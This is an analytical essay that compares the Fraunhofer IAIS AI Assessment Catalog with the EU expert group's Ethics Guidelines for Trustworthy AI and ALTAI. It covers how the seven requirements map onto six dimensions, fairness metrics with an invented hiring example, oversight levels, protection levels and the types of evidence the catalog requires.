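# The Zertifizierte KI assessment catalog compared with the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI and ALTAI

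## 2018–2019: From the EU's seven requirements to six German assessment dimensions

The AI Assessment Catalog is a guide of about 160 pages for judging whether an artificial intelligence (AI) application is trustworthy. The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS), a German research institute near Bonn, published it in German in July 2021 and in English in January 2023. It is written for developers who want to build trustworthy applications and for assessors who have to examine them (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*).

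The catalog has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. It adapts them from the seven requirements that a European expert group published in April 2019 in its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. In July 2020 the same group turned the requirements into a list of questions for self-assessment, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). Some of the seven requirements have a much smaller place in the catalog, and one has no counterpart among the six dimensions.

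### The expert group and its requirements

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) in June 2018 to advise it on AI strategy. According to *Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Mock, Schmitz and colleagues, 2021), the group had 52 members from universities, civil society and industry. The Commission's web page on the group, *Hochrangige Expertengruppe für künstliche Intelligenz*, lists four publications. The Ethics Guidelines came first, followed by 33 recommendations on policy and investment. The Commission then extended the group's mandate by a year, which the group used to try out the guidelines. The mandate ended in July 2020 with the last two publications, ALTAI and a paper on the public sector, health care and manufacturing.

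The group started from four ethical principles. Respect for human autonomy means that people stay free to decide for themselves. Prevention of harm covers physical and mental injury and, in the group's reading, loss of privacy. Fairness rules out unjustified disadvantage, and explicability means that people can find out what a system does and why. From these the group derived its seven requirements:

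1. Human agency and oversight: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, it should not manipulate them or make them over-reliant, and trained staff should be able to oversee and stop it.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system should resist attacks, tolerate faults, reach a sufficient level of accuracy and have a fallback plan.
3. Privacy and data governance: developers should comply with data protection law and control the quality of their data and access to them.
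4. Transparency: records should make decisions traceable, and users and affected people should get explanations they can understand, along with information on the system's purpose and limits.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers should avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible to the widest possible range of users and involve stakeholders in its design.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: developers should assess what the system does to the environment, to work and skills, and to society and democracy.
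7. Accountability: the organisation should make audits possible, manage risks, document the trade-offs it makes and offer redress to people whom the system harms.

Mock and colleagues remark that these headings are open to wide interpretation because the HLEG did not specify how far a system must meet a requirement or by what means. The Ethics Guidelines did contain a preliminary checklist, which the HLEG revised into ALTAI after a consultation that included fifty interviews with companies.

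### A certification project in North Rhine-Westphalia

KI.NRW, a platform of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia that links AI research with business, set out to develop a certification system in which accredited inspectors would examine AI applications. Cremers, Englander and colleagues laid the foundations in *Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper that IAIS published in 2019, after the Ethics Guidelines had come out. They hoped that a neutral check would create trust among companies and users and let buyers compare suppliers. In his preface, the state's economics minister, Andreas Pinkwart, spoke of a quality mark, "AI made in Germany".

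Three institutions led the project. IAIS contributed the computer science, the University of Bonn the philosophy and the University of Cologne the law. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which has long experience with standards for testing IT products, was a partner in drafting the planned catalog of tests.

The team planned to publish a first version of that catalog at the beginning of 2020 and then start certifying, but the catalog came out a year and a half late. All ten of its authors belonged to IAIS or to the computer science department at Bonn, and the philosophers and lawyers who had signed the white paper were not among them. IAIS produced the catalog, and a new KI.NRW flagship project, Zertifizierte KI ("Certified AI"), continued the work, as Pinkwart had announced in a foreword.

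### Reasons for departing from the HLEG

The white paper's six "audit areas" are the same as the catalog's six dimensions, except that "security" later became "safety and security". Cremers and colleagues said they were building on the HLEG's recommendations and gave reasons for going further.

The team thought the HLEG's recommendations were too general. In its view, they left out the law, particularly the specific features of national legal systems, and lacked ethical requirements precise enough for an inspector to certify. The team added law to the HLEG's ethical framework and described each area more specifically. It also drew the boundaries of the six areas so that, as far as possible, an individual specialist could evaluate each one.

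The complaint about national law is true, though hardly a fault in the HLEG's guidelines, which were written for the whole EU. The catalog's chapter on fairness shows the practical value of using national law. Where the HLEG spoke of avoiding unfair bias, Poretschkin and colleagues start from the grounds of discrimination in Germany's General Equal Treatment Act: ethnic origin or nationality, gender, religion or ideology, disability, age and sexual identity. A developer has to go through that list, judge which grounds matter for the application, and add any other group that the application might treat unfairly. This is much easier to check than a general duty to be fair.

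The Ethics Guidelines already came with a checklist, but the HLEG had written it for organisations assessing themselves. It did not define what counts as a pass, which an inspector needs to know before signing a certificate.

The rule about individual specialists probably influenced the choice of dimensions most. A data protection officer can review data protection, and a security engineer can review protection against attacks, but it is nobody's job to approve an application's effect on democracy. Cremers and colleagues do not give this as a reason for leaving such themes out, but it is consistent with the themes they kept.

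### How the seven map onto the six

In a footnote to the catalog, Poretschkin and colleagues acknowledge that they adapted their dimensions from the HLEG's requirements. They divide the dimensions into nineteen risk areas, each of which groups risks that similar measures can reduce. Five of these areas are called "control of dynamics", one in each dimension except autonomy and control. They cover what may go wrong later, when the outside world changes or the system keeps learning in use. The table leaves them out and matches the other fourteen with the requirements closest to them.

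| HLEG requirement | Dimension and risk areas in the catalog | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human agency and oversight | Autonomy and control: task distribution between humans and the AI application; information and empowerment of users and affected persons | Takes over user information that the HLEG had under transparency |
| 2. Technical robustness and safety | Reliability: standard cases; robustness; intercepting errors at model level; uncertainty estimation. Safety and security: functional safety; integrity and availability | Becomes two dimensions |
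| 3. Privacy and data governance | Data protection: personal data; business-relevant information | Adds trade secrets; data quality moves to other dimensions |
| 4. Transparency | Transparency: for users and affected persons; for experts | Gains auditability from requirement 7 |
| 5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness: fairness | No risk area for accessibility or stakeholder participation |
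| 6. Societal and environmental well-being | None | No dimension or risk area |
| 7. Accountability | Transparency: auditability | Trade-offs move to a final assessment across dimensions; no risk area for redress |

The second requirement gained most from being split, because its two halves, reliability and security, correspond to two layers of an AI application. The core is the trained model with its immediate data processing, which IAIS calls the AI component. The ordinary software around it feeds it inputs, monitors it and acts on its outputs. Cremers and colleagues used reliability to cover the component itself, which should cope with noisy or hostile inputs and indicate how uncertain it is. Security covers the surrounding software, which has to catch the failure when the component cannot cope. The split also suited the standards and testing methods available in 2019. Inspectors could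 already check security against existing standards, although none had been written for AI, while testing a neural network for reliability required new methods.

Cremers and colleagues extended data protection to information that identifies no person but still needs protecting, such as machine data from which a competitor could learn how heavily a factory uses its equipment or how often errors occur. They also separated data quality from data protection, whereas the HLEG had grouped data quality with privacy. In the catalog, assessors consider biased or unrepresentative data under fairness, and poor coverage or faulty labels when judging how well the application works. This separation is sensible because a data set can comply fully with privacy law and still be useless for training.

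Of the EU requirements that survived, accountability was narrowed the most. For the HLEG, it included who answers for a system and how an injured person obtains redress. The risk area "auditability" covers only the risk that nobody has sufficiently documented and verified how the application was developed and how it runs. Good records help to establish responsibility after an accident, but they do not assign it. The white paper's legal chapter includes the question of how machine learning changes individual liability, but this did not become an audit area. Cremers and colleagues also held that an application need not be transparent to the outside world unless society has a predominant interest in understanding it.

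### What has no dimension of its own

None of the six dimensions or nineteen risk areas is about the environment, work, democracy, accessibility, participation or redress, but the German documents do touch on most of these themes.

The white paper is the broader of the two. Cremers and colleagues opened their chapter on audit areas by listing what certification should protect, including individual freedom, equal treatment, the environment and constitutional democracy. They wanted developers to involve everyone whom an application affects, directly or indirectly. Under autonomy, they added that users should learn how to complain and that information should suit people with special needs. The team was therefore aware of these themes, but none of the six audit areas that follow mentions the environment or democracy.

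The catalog covers the environment, accessibility and participation less fully. Poretschkin and colleagues mention the environment as something a malfunction might affect, but they mean the application's immediate surroundings. They cover part of accessibility by listing disability among the grounds of discrimination and requiring voice control to work for people with particular accents. On participation, they write that users and affected persons should be able to intervene and give feedback once an application is running. The HLEG went further in its fifth requirement, under which developers should choose their definition of fairness in consultation with the groups concerned. For the fairness risk area, the catalog requires the developer to identify those groups, choose a definition and justify it in writing, but not to consult them.

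Work is covered a little better, because the division of tasks between people and machines has its own risk area. It covers whether users keep enough freedom when working with the application and whether the application has too much autonomy. It does not cover whether users will keep their jobs or the skills for them.

### The authors' own crosswalk

According to the catalog, testing a product is not enough, and the discussion of trustworthy AI must also lead to governance frameworks inside organisations. For details, it refers readers to a study that IAIS published in October 2021. All six people who wrote that study also worked on the catalog, so the study is the nearest thing to an official account of how the two schemes fit together.

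Mock and colleagues wrote the study for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether a draft international standard for managing AI in organisations, which later became ISO/IEC 42001, would help companies meet the demands of European and German bodies. They compared the draft with ALTAI, the Commission's proposed AI regulation and the BSI's criteria for AI cloud services. Microsoft sponsored the work, and IAIS belonged to the German committee that mirrors the international group drafting the standard. Both facts are reasons for caution about the study's favourable verdict on the draft, but they matter less for how it sorts ALTAI's items, because neither Microsoft nor the committee had much to gain from that.

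Mock and colleagues sorted the items from two perspectives. The product perspective covers the properties of the AI system, and the organisational perspective covers the roles, processes and resources of the company behind it. They arranged the technical items under the catalog's six dimensions, with extra tables for trade-offs and for monitoring after release. They grouped risk management, resources, accountability and data governance separately, as organisational processes.

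The table on risk management contains the societal and environmental items, including the evaluation of harm to the environment and the assessment of effects on society and democracy. It also lists stakeholder participation under requirement 4, which must be a mistake, since the study's own summary of the HLEG guidelines puts it under requirement 5. Redress is in the table on accountability. The study therefore treats most of what the catalog lacks as the organisation's responsibility.

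Two themes stayed on the technical side. The fairness table has a column for accessibility beside the one for non-discrimination, although the catalog has no risk area for accessibility. The duties to inform workers, ensure they understand the system and offer them training appear under human oversight. The HLEG also wanted developers to consult workers and counter the loss of skills, but none of the tables has an entry for either point.

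Leaving a theme to risk management only helps if the organisation counts harm to other people as a risk. Mock and colleagues give an example, which they call exaggerated, of a provider that defines risk as anything that threatens its profits. The provider discovers that its system may discriminate against users, calculates that compensating them would cost less than fixing the problem, and sets aside a budget for the claims. By its own definition, it has managed the risk successfully, even though the discrimination continues.

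The draft standard partly closed this loophole by recommending that organisations assess the impact of their systems on individuals and society, including the environment, health, culture and values. According to the study, however, the HLEG also considered effects on fundamental rights, democracy, work and skills. Some of the themes missing from the catalog were therefore missing from the draft as well.

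### Is the narrowing justified?

A critic can fairly say that the catalog overlooks harms to society. An application might satisfy every criterion in all six dimensions while wasting electricity or eroding a profession, and the assessor would have no heading under which to record that. When Poretschkin and colleagues explain how to rate the stakes, they list injury, property damage and non-material harm to users or affected persons, along with indirect losses, such as money the organisation loses when its reputation is damaged. Here, too, they leave out harm to the public at large.

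The catalog tests one application at a time, for risks that come from machine learning. That seems a good reason not to assess effects on democracy. Many systems and millions of users together affect public debate, and an inspector with the documents for a single application could not measure those effects. Redress depends mainly on the company rather than the application, since a company can change its complaints procedure without changing the software.

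The reply is less convincing for energy use and effects on work. The electricity used to train a model is specific to that application and results directly from the use of machine learning. The catalog also goes beyond risks that are new with AI. It includes data protection, an old concern with its own laws, on the grounds that AI makes it much more pressing. One could say the same of the loss of skills among people who let a machine make judgements for them. A seventh dimension for energy use and effects on work would have fit the catalog's own rules, even if a specialist to assess it would have been harder to find.

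## 2020–2021: How ALTAI and the catalog turn a requirement into a check

Both the HLEG and IAIS had to turn broad headings into checks a team could run on a particular system. The HLEG wrote questions for the team to answer, while IAIS wrote instructions for building an argument in which the team sets its own pass marks and shows whether the system meets them.

### From the pilot list to ALTAI

Organisations tried out the HLEG's preliminary checklist between 26 June and 1 December 2019, according to *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020), a summary on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Global Tech. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) reports over 350 participants. Besides the fifty company interviews, the HLEG collected comments on the AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum. DataEthics.eu's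 *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* reports that the HLEG also ran two public questionnaires, one for technical and one for non-technical stakeholders.

The feedback concerned the list's feasibility, content, structure and relation to existing rules. *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, describes the changes that followed on the website that hosts ALTAI. The group shortened the list, made its wording consistent and used fewer ambiguous adjectives. It also separated legal obligations from recommendations, removed overlaps and added jumps between questions. It presented the final version on 17 July 2020.

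ALTAI's section on unfair bias includes the question about diverse and representative data twice, in almost the same words. Another question is whether the team's definition of fairness is "commonly used and implemented" in any phase of setting up the system. A team that consistently uses an unusual definition would not know whether to answer yes or no.

### How a team works through ALTAI

The HLEG recommends assessing fundamental rights before starting the list. The suggested questions cover discrimination, children's rights, data protection, and freedom of expression and assembly. The list has a section for each of the seven requirements, with main questions and follow-ups.

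Some questions are about the system, such as whether people could be confused about whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. Many more begin with "Did you" and are about steps the team should have taken, such as setting up a procedure for results in which the system has low confidence. A glossary explains the technical terms.

No single specialist can answer all of this, so the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends a team of designers, developers, data scientists, procurement officers, legal staff, managers and the front-end staff who will work with the system. It advises teams that get stuck to look for help on the AI Alliance or take outside advice.

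The web version colour-codes its questions. Those on a white background are for describing the system, and answers to blue ones contribute to the recommendations. Red text marks where the team rates its own compliance with a requirement. At the end, the tool draws a chart of these ratings and lists its recommendations, both of which are confidential. The HLEG does not guarantee that a system with good ratings meets the requirements. The Insight Centre, which hosts the tool, calls it a prototype and advises against entering personal information or intellectual property. A company that follows this advice has to keep its answers fairly general.

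ALTAI is voluntary, and organisations may leave out questions or add their own. When the list came out, Inside Global Tech noted that there was no certification scheme that would let a company show it had followed the list.

A "yes" in ALTAI usually means that a procedure exists. Under technical robustness, for example, the HLEG asks whether the team has defined risk metrics and risk levels for each use of the system. The team can truthfully say yes whatever levels it chose. This is a weakness if someone uses the answers as proof, but it matters less if the aim is to get data scientists and front-end staff to discuss the system together.

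### The catalog's chain from risk to verdict

Poretschkin and colleagues divide an assessment into two phases. In the first, the team works down from a general dimension to specific criteria. In the second, it works back up from its evidence to a judgement. The team can skip any dimension in which a failure would do little damage. In each risk area of the others, it takes five steps:

1. It analyses the risks of this particular application. An error in handwriting recognition is tolerable if the software only suggests how to complete a word, but much less so if it verifies signatures on contracts.
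2. It sets an objective, which states when the remaining risk would be acceptable.
3. It translates the objective into criteria. Where possible, a criterion consists of a metric and a target interval, the range in which the result has to fall. Otherwise the team states it in words.
4. It documents its measures, which either reduce the risk or test whether the risk is under control.
5. It makes an overall assessment of the risk area, explaining how far the measures satisfy the criteria and recording every shortfall.

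The catalog sorts measures by where they take effect: the data, the AI component, the embedding (the surrounding software) or the operation of the finished application. To make a system fairer, a team could give some training examples more weight, change what the model optimises during training, correct its outputs afterwards or monitor its decisions in use. This sorting helps because a later stage can undo what an earlier one achieved. A model might score job applicants fairly while the surrounding software hides everyone who left an optional field blank. The catalog therefore has one fairness test for the AI component and another for the whole application.

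The measures are suggestions. A team may add its own and does not have to take all of those listed, which would rarely be feasible. The test is whether the measures together reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Missing a criterion does not automatically mean failing the assessment. The team carries the shortfall forward to a summary of the dimension, where it rates the remaining risks as negligible, acceptable though not negligible, or unacceptable. In the final assessment across all dimensions, the team may be able to justify a gap by showing that it results from an unavoidable trade-off.

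### Why there are no universal thresholds

The catalog illustrates a good criterion with an example from a German roadmap for AI standards. The BLEU score measures how closely a machine translation matches a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The roadmap recommends a score of at least 35 for translating social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters.

Poretschkin and colleagues wanted the catalog to work for every kind of machine learning application, and any fixed minimum would have been too lax for some and too strict for others. They borrowed the approach of IT security testers, who derive a product's requirements from an analysis of its risks. The catalog lists accepted metrics, and the team behind an application has to choose among them, set the target interval and justify both choices.

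Translation is an easy case because people largely agree on what a good translation is. *The why and how of trustworthy AI* (Schmitz, Akila and colleagues, 2022) points out that some aspects of trustworthiness have no obvious metric, such as how much autonomy an application leaves its users. For fairness, researchers have proposed over 20 metrics, but no official body has said which to use in a given case or what result is acceptable. Four of the paper's five authors also worked on the catalog, so they had tried to solve these problems themselves.

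Because the catalog leaves the threshold open, two developers of similar products can set different limits and both follow the catalog correctly. Even a sensible limit can miss the errors that matter most in a particular use. BLEU measures overall similarity, so a translation of a medical letter could score well and still get the dose of a drug wrong. The risk analysis should show that such a case needs a second criterion, but only if the team thinks of the problem.

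### Fairness in the two documents

ALTAI has fifteen questions on avoiding unfair bias, including follow-ups, and others on accessibility and participation. The table lists the main bias questions next to the catalog's steps.

| Step | What the HLEG asks in ALTAI | What the catalog requires the team to document |
|---|---|---|
| Groups at risk | Did you identify who could be affected, directly or indirectly? | Which groups the application might disadvantage, and which characteristics in the data identify them |
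| Meaning of fairness | Did you consider other definitions and consult the communities affected? | Which unequal treatment is acceptable in this use, which is not, and whether the distinction is lawful |
| Metric | Did you use a quantitative analysis or metrics to test your definition? | The formal definition, the metric and the target interval, with reasons for each |
| Data | Did you consider whether the data are diverse and representative? | A metric for bias in the training data, the result, and any correction or the reason for making none |
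| Testing | Did you test for specific groups or problematic uses? | Results on data that the model did not see in training, then results for the whole application |
| Operation | Do you monitor for bias throughout the life cycle, and can people report it? | How and how often the team checks the outputs, and who watches for changes in the law |

The two documents cover much of the same material, but the catalog requires more precise answers. On fairness, for example, Poretschkin and colleagues write that charging people different insurance premiums by age may be appropriate, because age can be related to what they cost the insurer, but that basing car insurance premiums on gender is undesirable. A team has to decide which differences in treatment are acceptable in its own application before it chooses a metric.

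An appendix to the criterion lists nineteen definitions of fairness. A team may use another definition if it explains why, and must say how it deals with definitions that conflict.

The catalog also covers what happens after release. A system may learn new biases if the team retrains it on data that users have labelled, or a change in the law may make a previously acceptable distinction illegal. If the team improves the system for one group in response, the team must then show that the change has not put another group at a disadvantage.

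### An illustrative hiring system

Suppose that an employer uses an AI system to decide which applicants to invite to an interview. The numbers below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | |
| Invited | 180 | 80 | |
| Qualified | 200 | 100 | |
| Qualified and invited | 150 | 72 | |
| Invitation rate, all applicants | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Invitation rate, qualified applicants | 75% | 72% | 3 points |

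The team has decided to accept a gap of up to 5 percentage points. One of the catalog's definitions, statistical parity, compares the invitation rates of all applicants, and the system fails it by a wide margin. Another, equal opportunity, compares the rates among qualified applicants only, and the system passes.

The two results differ mainly because a third of the applicants in group A are qualified, but only a quarter of those in group B are. The system invites 75% of the qualified applicants in group A and 7.5% of the unqualified ones (30 out of 400). If it invited people from group B at the same rates, 24.4% of that group would get an interview. The overall gap would still be 5.6 points, which is over the limit.

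The team also cannot easily fix one result without spoiling the other. To reduce the overall gap to 5 points without changing anything for group A, it would have to invite 20 more people from group B. If all 20 were qualified, the system would invite 92% of the qualified applicants in group B and 75% of those in group A, so it would fail the equal opportunity test. To pass both tests, the team could give at most eight of the 20 extra places to qualified people.

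In ALTAI, the team could answer "yes" when asked whether it has a procedure against bias, has tested for specific groups and uses a metric, whichever metric it had chosen. The follow-up question about other definitions might lead the team to discover the 10-point gap, but it would not have to write down why it preferred one definition to another.

The catalog requires a team to choose a definition of fairness and defend it. One team might write that the employer's duty is to give qualified people an equal chance, choose equal opportunity with a limit of 5 points, and report a gap of 3. It would also have to explain how it dealt with the conflict with statistical parity. Another team might argue that past discrimination has made group B look less qualified than it is, choose statistical parity, report a gap of 10 points, and then either change the system or record the shortfall. Both teams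 would have followed the catalog, because it doesn't prescribe which definition to use. An outsider can at least see what each team chose and dispute its reasons.

The first team's pass is also uncertain, because with only 200 and 100 qualified applicants, chance alone could shift the measured gap by about 10 points in either direction. The catalog requires the team to describe its test data and justify the selection, but its fairness criteria do not mention a margin of error.

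Some of the HLEG's questions would uncover problems that neither metric can detect. Equal opportunity depends on who counts as qualified. If the employer took that label from its past hiring decisions, any prejudice in those decisions would be built into the metric. The catalog warns that historical data may contain bias, but people from group B may be better placed to say which requirement keeps them out. The HLEG asks whether the team consulted such people about the definition of fairness, and gives representatives of elderly and disabled people as examples. It also asks whether the interface works with screen readers. A blind applicant who cannot complete the online form is not among the 1,000 applicants in the table, so no calculation from it will reveal the problem.

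### Human oversight

ALTAI has 19 questions on human agency and oversight, according to the web page *Human Agency and Oversight*. Among other things, the HLEG asks whether the system could interfere with people's decisions in unintended ways, how humans oversee it, and whether the team can detect and respond to harmful effects.

The glossary distinguishes three forms of oversight. With a human in the loop, someone can intervene in every decision, which the HLEG says is often neither possible nor desirable. A human on the loop can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation. A human in command oversees the system's wider effects and decides whether, when and how to use it.

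Poretschkin and colleagues use a four-level scale of how much the application does by itself. At the lowest level, the application only assists, and people make every decision. An application with a human in the loop needs a person's confirmation to complete a task. One with a human on the loop normally works alone, but people supervise it and can correct its decisions afterwards. One with a human out of the loop, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, lets people only switch it on and give it basic settings. The two documents define "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently, so a team cannot simply copy its answer from one to the other.

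If the hiring system sends rejections automatically and a recruiter can reverse them later, it has a human on the loop in the catalog's sense. The team would have to justify this level and describe how recruiters can intervene, what they need to know to do so, and how applicants can complain. It would also have to plan for a shutdown. In one of the catalog's examples, the reason is discrimination that the team cannot fix immediately. The team would have to specify who would switch the system off and how the employer would find people to read 1,000 applications without it.

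The criterion is a justified level of autonomy, not a number, so an assessor has to judge the reasons given, much as a reader of ALTAI answers would. The catalog still requires more detail. "We have a human on the loop" would answer the HLEG's question about the form of oversight but would be only the start of the documentation the catalog requires.

Consultation appears here, though not among the catalog's fairness measures. The catalog suggests documenting which groups and organisations took part in developing the application, particularly in dividing the work between people and machine. The team should record whether it gave these groups and organisations a description of the application, compared alternative designs and considered their opinions. An employer could use this measure to involve its works council, although the catalog does not make any single measure compulsory.

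The HLEG also asks, under societal well-being, whether the system could cause workers to lose skills and what the team has done about it. Poretschkin and colleagues mention this problem but leave it aside as above the level of their catalog. But it directly affects oversight, because recruiters who no longer read applications may become worse at noticing when the system has misjudged one. The catalog's risk analysis covers part of the problem by requiring the team to examine whether users could still take over the system's work in the long term if it failed.

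## 2021: How the catalog decides what to examine and what counts as proof

Before a team starts the five steps for each risk area, it must decide which of the six dimensions to examine. It begins with a short profile of the application, covering what it does, what data goes in and comes out, where people will use it and where they should not. Poretschkin and colleagues keep the profile brief because the details come later. In a footnote, they note that longer questionnaires already exist and name ALTAI as one that covers a broad spectrum.

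### Protection levels

The team next gives each dimension a protection level of low, medium or high, depending on how much damage a failure could do. Poretschkin and colleagues took this method from IT-Grundschutz, the BSI's scheme for basic IT security. The team must justify each rating in writing. If the rating is low, the team can skip the dimension. Medium and high ratings lead to the same steps, but the team must take the level into account when it judges the remaining risks.

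What counts as damage differs between dimensions. For fairness, it is mainly the effect on the people concerned, and the company's reputation hardly matters. For transparency, the team considers whether people could still use the application safely and sensibly without understanding its outputs. For reliability, it considers the worst that could happen if nobody corrected a wrong output. The table gives some of the catalog's examples.

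| Dimension | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Predicting machine failures | Recognising faces in social media photos | Deciding who gets a visa |
| Autonomy and control | Identifying plants | Giving users advice on fitness and nutrition | Changing a carer's voice so that dementia patients think they are talking to a relative |
| Transparency | Controlling access to a building by facial recognition | Blocking inappropriate images on social networks | Making a medical diagnosis |
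| Reliability | Not available | Planning routes | Detecting pedestrians for a self-driving car |
| Safety and security | Composing music | Moving goods in a warehouse | Deciding on medical treatment |
| Data protection | Predicting markets with a standard product | Processing data on leisure interests | Processing patient files |

The reliability dimension can never be rated low, for two reasons. First, if wrong outputs could do no real harm, even to the company's earnings or reputation, a random generator could replace the application and there would be little point in assessing it. Second, the other dimensions presuppose that the application basically works. For example, it makes little sense to check how well a system explains its answers if they are no better than chance.

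The music example fits this rule badly because Poretschkin and colleagues expect no financial damage if the application fails. The application's developers would have to either rate reliability as medium anyway or conclude that the application needs no assessment.

The rule that a low rating requires no further examination also has an exception. If a team rates safety and security as low but relies on the surrounding software to respond when the AI component detects an input it cannot handle, the team must still examine functional safety, the risk area that covers such responses.

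### How the HLEG sets the scope

The Ethics Guidelines have no comparable filter. All seven requirements apply to every system, and the context determines how much weight each one gets.

In the 2019 pilot list, which the website Ethics Guides quotes, the fundamental rights impact assessment was one of the questions under human agency and oversight, and it applied only where a system could harm fundamental rights. For ALTAI, the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) moved it ahead of the whole list. The HLEG's *Fundamental Rights* page on the ALTAI website has sample questions based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the European Convention on Human Rights and the European Social Charter. The team considers, for example, whether the system could stop someone from joining a union or taking part in a peaceful demonstration. For discrimination and children's rights, follow-up questions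 cover whether the team has processes to test for harm, monitor it and correct it.

According to its introduction, which DataEthics.eu reproduces, ALTAI is also meant to help organisations identify how a system might create risks and whether they need to take active measures against them. The question about risk metrics and risk levels, under technical robustness, is more specific, but the HLEG does not supply a scale, and the level a team chooses does not determine which other questions it has to answer. A team using ALTAI can skip questions without giving a reason, whereas a team using the catalog has to explain in writing why it skipped a dimension.

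### Two systems under both schemes

Suppose a factory uses an AI system to warn mechanics when a machine is likely to break down. Fairness is low, as in the catalog's example. Autonomy and control is probably low too, because the mechanics still decide what to repair. Reliability is at least medium, since a missed warning could stop production, and high if the breakdown could injure someone. That risk of injury would also raise the level for safety and security. Data protection could be medium or high because the machine data might show a competitor how busy the factory is. Transparency is probably medium if mechanics would waste time looking for the fault when the system doesn't explain its warning. The team could therefore skip two dimensions and concentrate on the other four.

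Under the HLEG's scheme, the team would quickly answer "no" to most of the sample questions on fundamental rights. Privacy might take longer, because managers could use the system to monitor workers if the data show who was operating each machine. Under ALTAI, the team would then consider the mechanics' jobs and skills, which have no protection level in the catalog.

Data about operators would also undermine the low rating for fairness. The system might learn to predict more breakdowns during a particular worker's shifts, and the factory might blame the worker when the real cause was an old machine. The catalog's medium level for fairness covers outputs that relate to a person only in a broad sense, which would include this prediction.

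The result is very different for a bank's credit-scoring system. The catalog lists automated lending as high for fairness and reliability, and account information as high for data protection. Transparency is high if the law entitles applicants to an explanation. The level for autonomy depends partly on whether the bank tells people that it uses AI, since one of the catalog's examples of a high level is a university admissions system that applicants do not know about. Safety and security would be medium or high because manipulation could cost the bank a lot of money, even though faulty scoring would not physically injure anyone. The bank would probably have to examine all six dimensions.

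In this case the two schemes overlap in much of what they require, but the HLEG gives the bank a better list of groups to start from. Its grounds of discrimination include property, birth and social origin, all of which could affect a credit score. The catalog's list, taken from German law, includes none of these, although the catalog would require the bank to add any other group at risk. The catalog is stricter once the groups are identified, because the bank must set a limit for unequal treatment and report whether the system stays within it.

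### The problem with personalised advertising

Poretschkin and colleagues give personalised advertising as an example of a low protection level for fairness, which conflicts with their own definition. To qualify as low, an application must not process personal data that could reveal a person's ethnic origin, religion or ideology, gender, sexual identity, age or disability. It must also have no effect on people's rights or on what they can do. An advertising system that chooses ads based on someone's searches and purchases will often fail the first condition, because such data can reveal a person's age, gender or religion even if nobody has stated them.

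The mistake may not matter much for shoe advertisements. But suppose the system learns that men click on advertisements for engineering jobs more often than women do, and then shows them mostly to men. Women miss the chance to apply, so the system also fails the second condition.

If the team had copied the catalog's example and rated fairness as low, it would have skipped every step that could reveal the problem, because it would not have had to identify the groups at risk, look for bias in the training data, compare results for men and women or monitor the system after release. It would therefore have had no results to show that its rating was wrong. The final judgement would not have corrected the mistake either, because it considers only dimensions rated medium or high.

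An alert assessor could still notice a problem if a team reports data on people's leisure interests in one chapter and rates fairness as low in another. The profile has to describe the input data, and the catalog lists such data as medium for data protection, so the team would need to explain the low fairness rating. This check works only if the assessor reads the ratings together and does not treat the catalog's examples as final.

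### What falls outside the catalog

The catalog covers only applications based on machine learning, including both simple methods, such as decision trees, and neural networks. Poretschkin and colleagues assume that an application has one AI component unless they state otherwise. A group of models that together produce one prediction counts as a single model. A team can assess several components separately, but the catalog does not address how they interact.

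That is a serious gap for a bank that uses one model to read applicants' documents and another to score them. Suppose each model is right 95% of the time when tested on its own. If their errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the combined system is right only about 90% of the time. Its accuracy could be much lower if the scoring model handles misread salaries poorly. Testing the finished application would show the combined error rate, but the catalog does not explain how to trace errors to the connection between the models.

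The team also has to decide which components belong to the AI application. In a self-driving car, software that checks the pedestrian detector's outputs is part of the application, but route planning is not. Within the application, the catalog covers risks that are specific to AI or that AI makes much more serious. It excludes code quality and hardware security, which other standards cover, and accidents that happen even though the AI works correctly. If the detector recognises a pedestrian in time but the car's braking distance is too long, the catalog does not treat the collision as a failure of the AI application.

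Poretschkin and colleagues intended the catalog to supplement existing tests, so these exclusions are reasonable for a car, which must pass many other inspections. Buyers of ordinary office software might more easily assume that a favourable verdict covers the whole product.

### Identifiers and types of evidence

Every instruction in the catalog has an identifier. In FN-R-CD-CR-01, for example, FN stands for fairness, R for risk area, CD for control of dynamics and CR-01 for the first criterion. Other codes mark the risk analysis, the measures and the overall assessment. The team can use the identifiers to refer to work it has documented elsewhere, and an assessor can use them to trace a claim back to the risk it is supposed to address. But the English edition uses DP-R-BI-ME-08 for two measures, one on federated learning (training a model without collecting all the data in one place) and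 one on storing and deleting data.

Each measure also has one or more labels for the evidence it requires:

- "Do" stands for documentation. It must enable a competent outsider to understand why the measure works.
- "Te" stands for a test report. It must describe how the team ran the test and what data it used, as well as the results.
- "Pr" stands for a description of a process. It must set out the planned steps in detail, even if the application is not yet in use.

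One of the more demanding tests checks heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its decision. The team retrains the model on images with randomly assigned labels and produces new heat maps. If these look much like the old ones, the heat map method is probably just picking out edges in the image and does not explain how the model decides.

Other measures require only documentation, even where a test would be useful. One example is the measure against model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a model by sending it carefully chosen queries. The team has to explain how well it has protected the model's sensitive characteristics but does not have to try the attack. A persuasive explanation could therefore hide a weakness that a short test would have exposed.

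An application can receive a favourable verdict before it goes into operation. At that stage, process descriptions only let the assessor judge whether the planned processes would be sufficient. A later assessment should check whether the company follows those processes.

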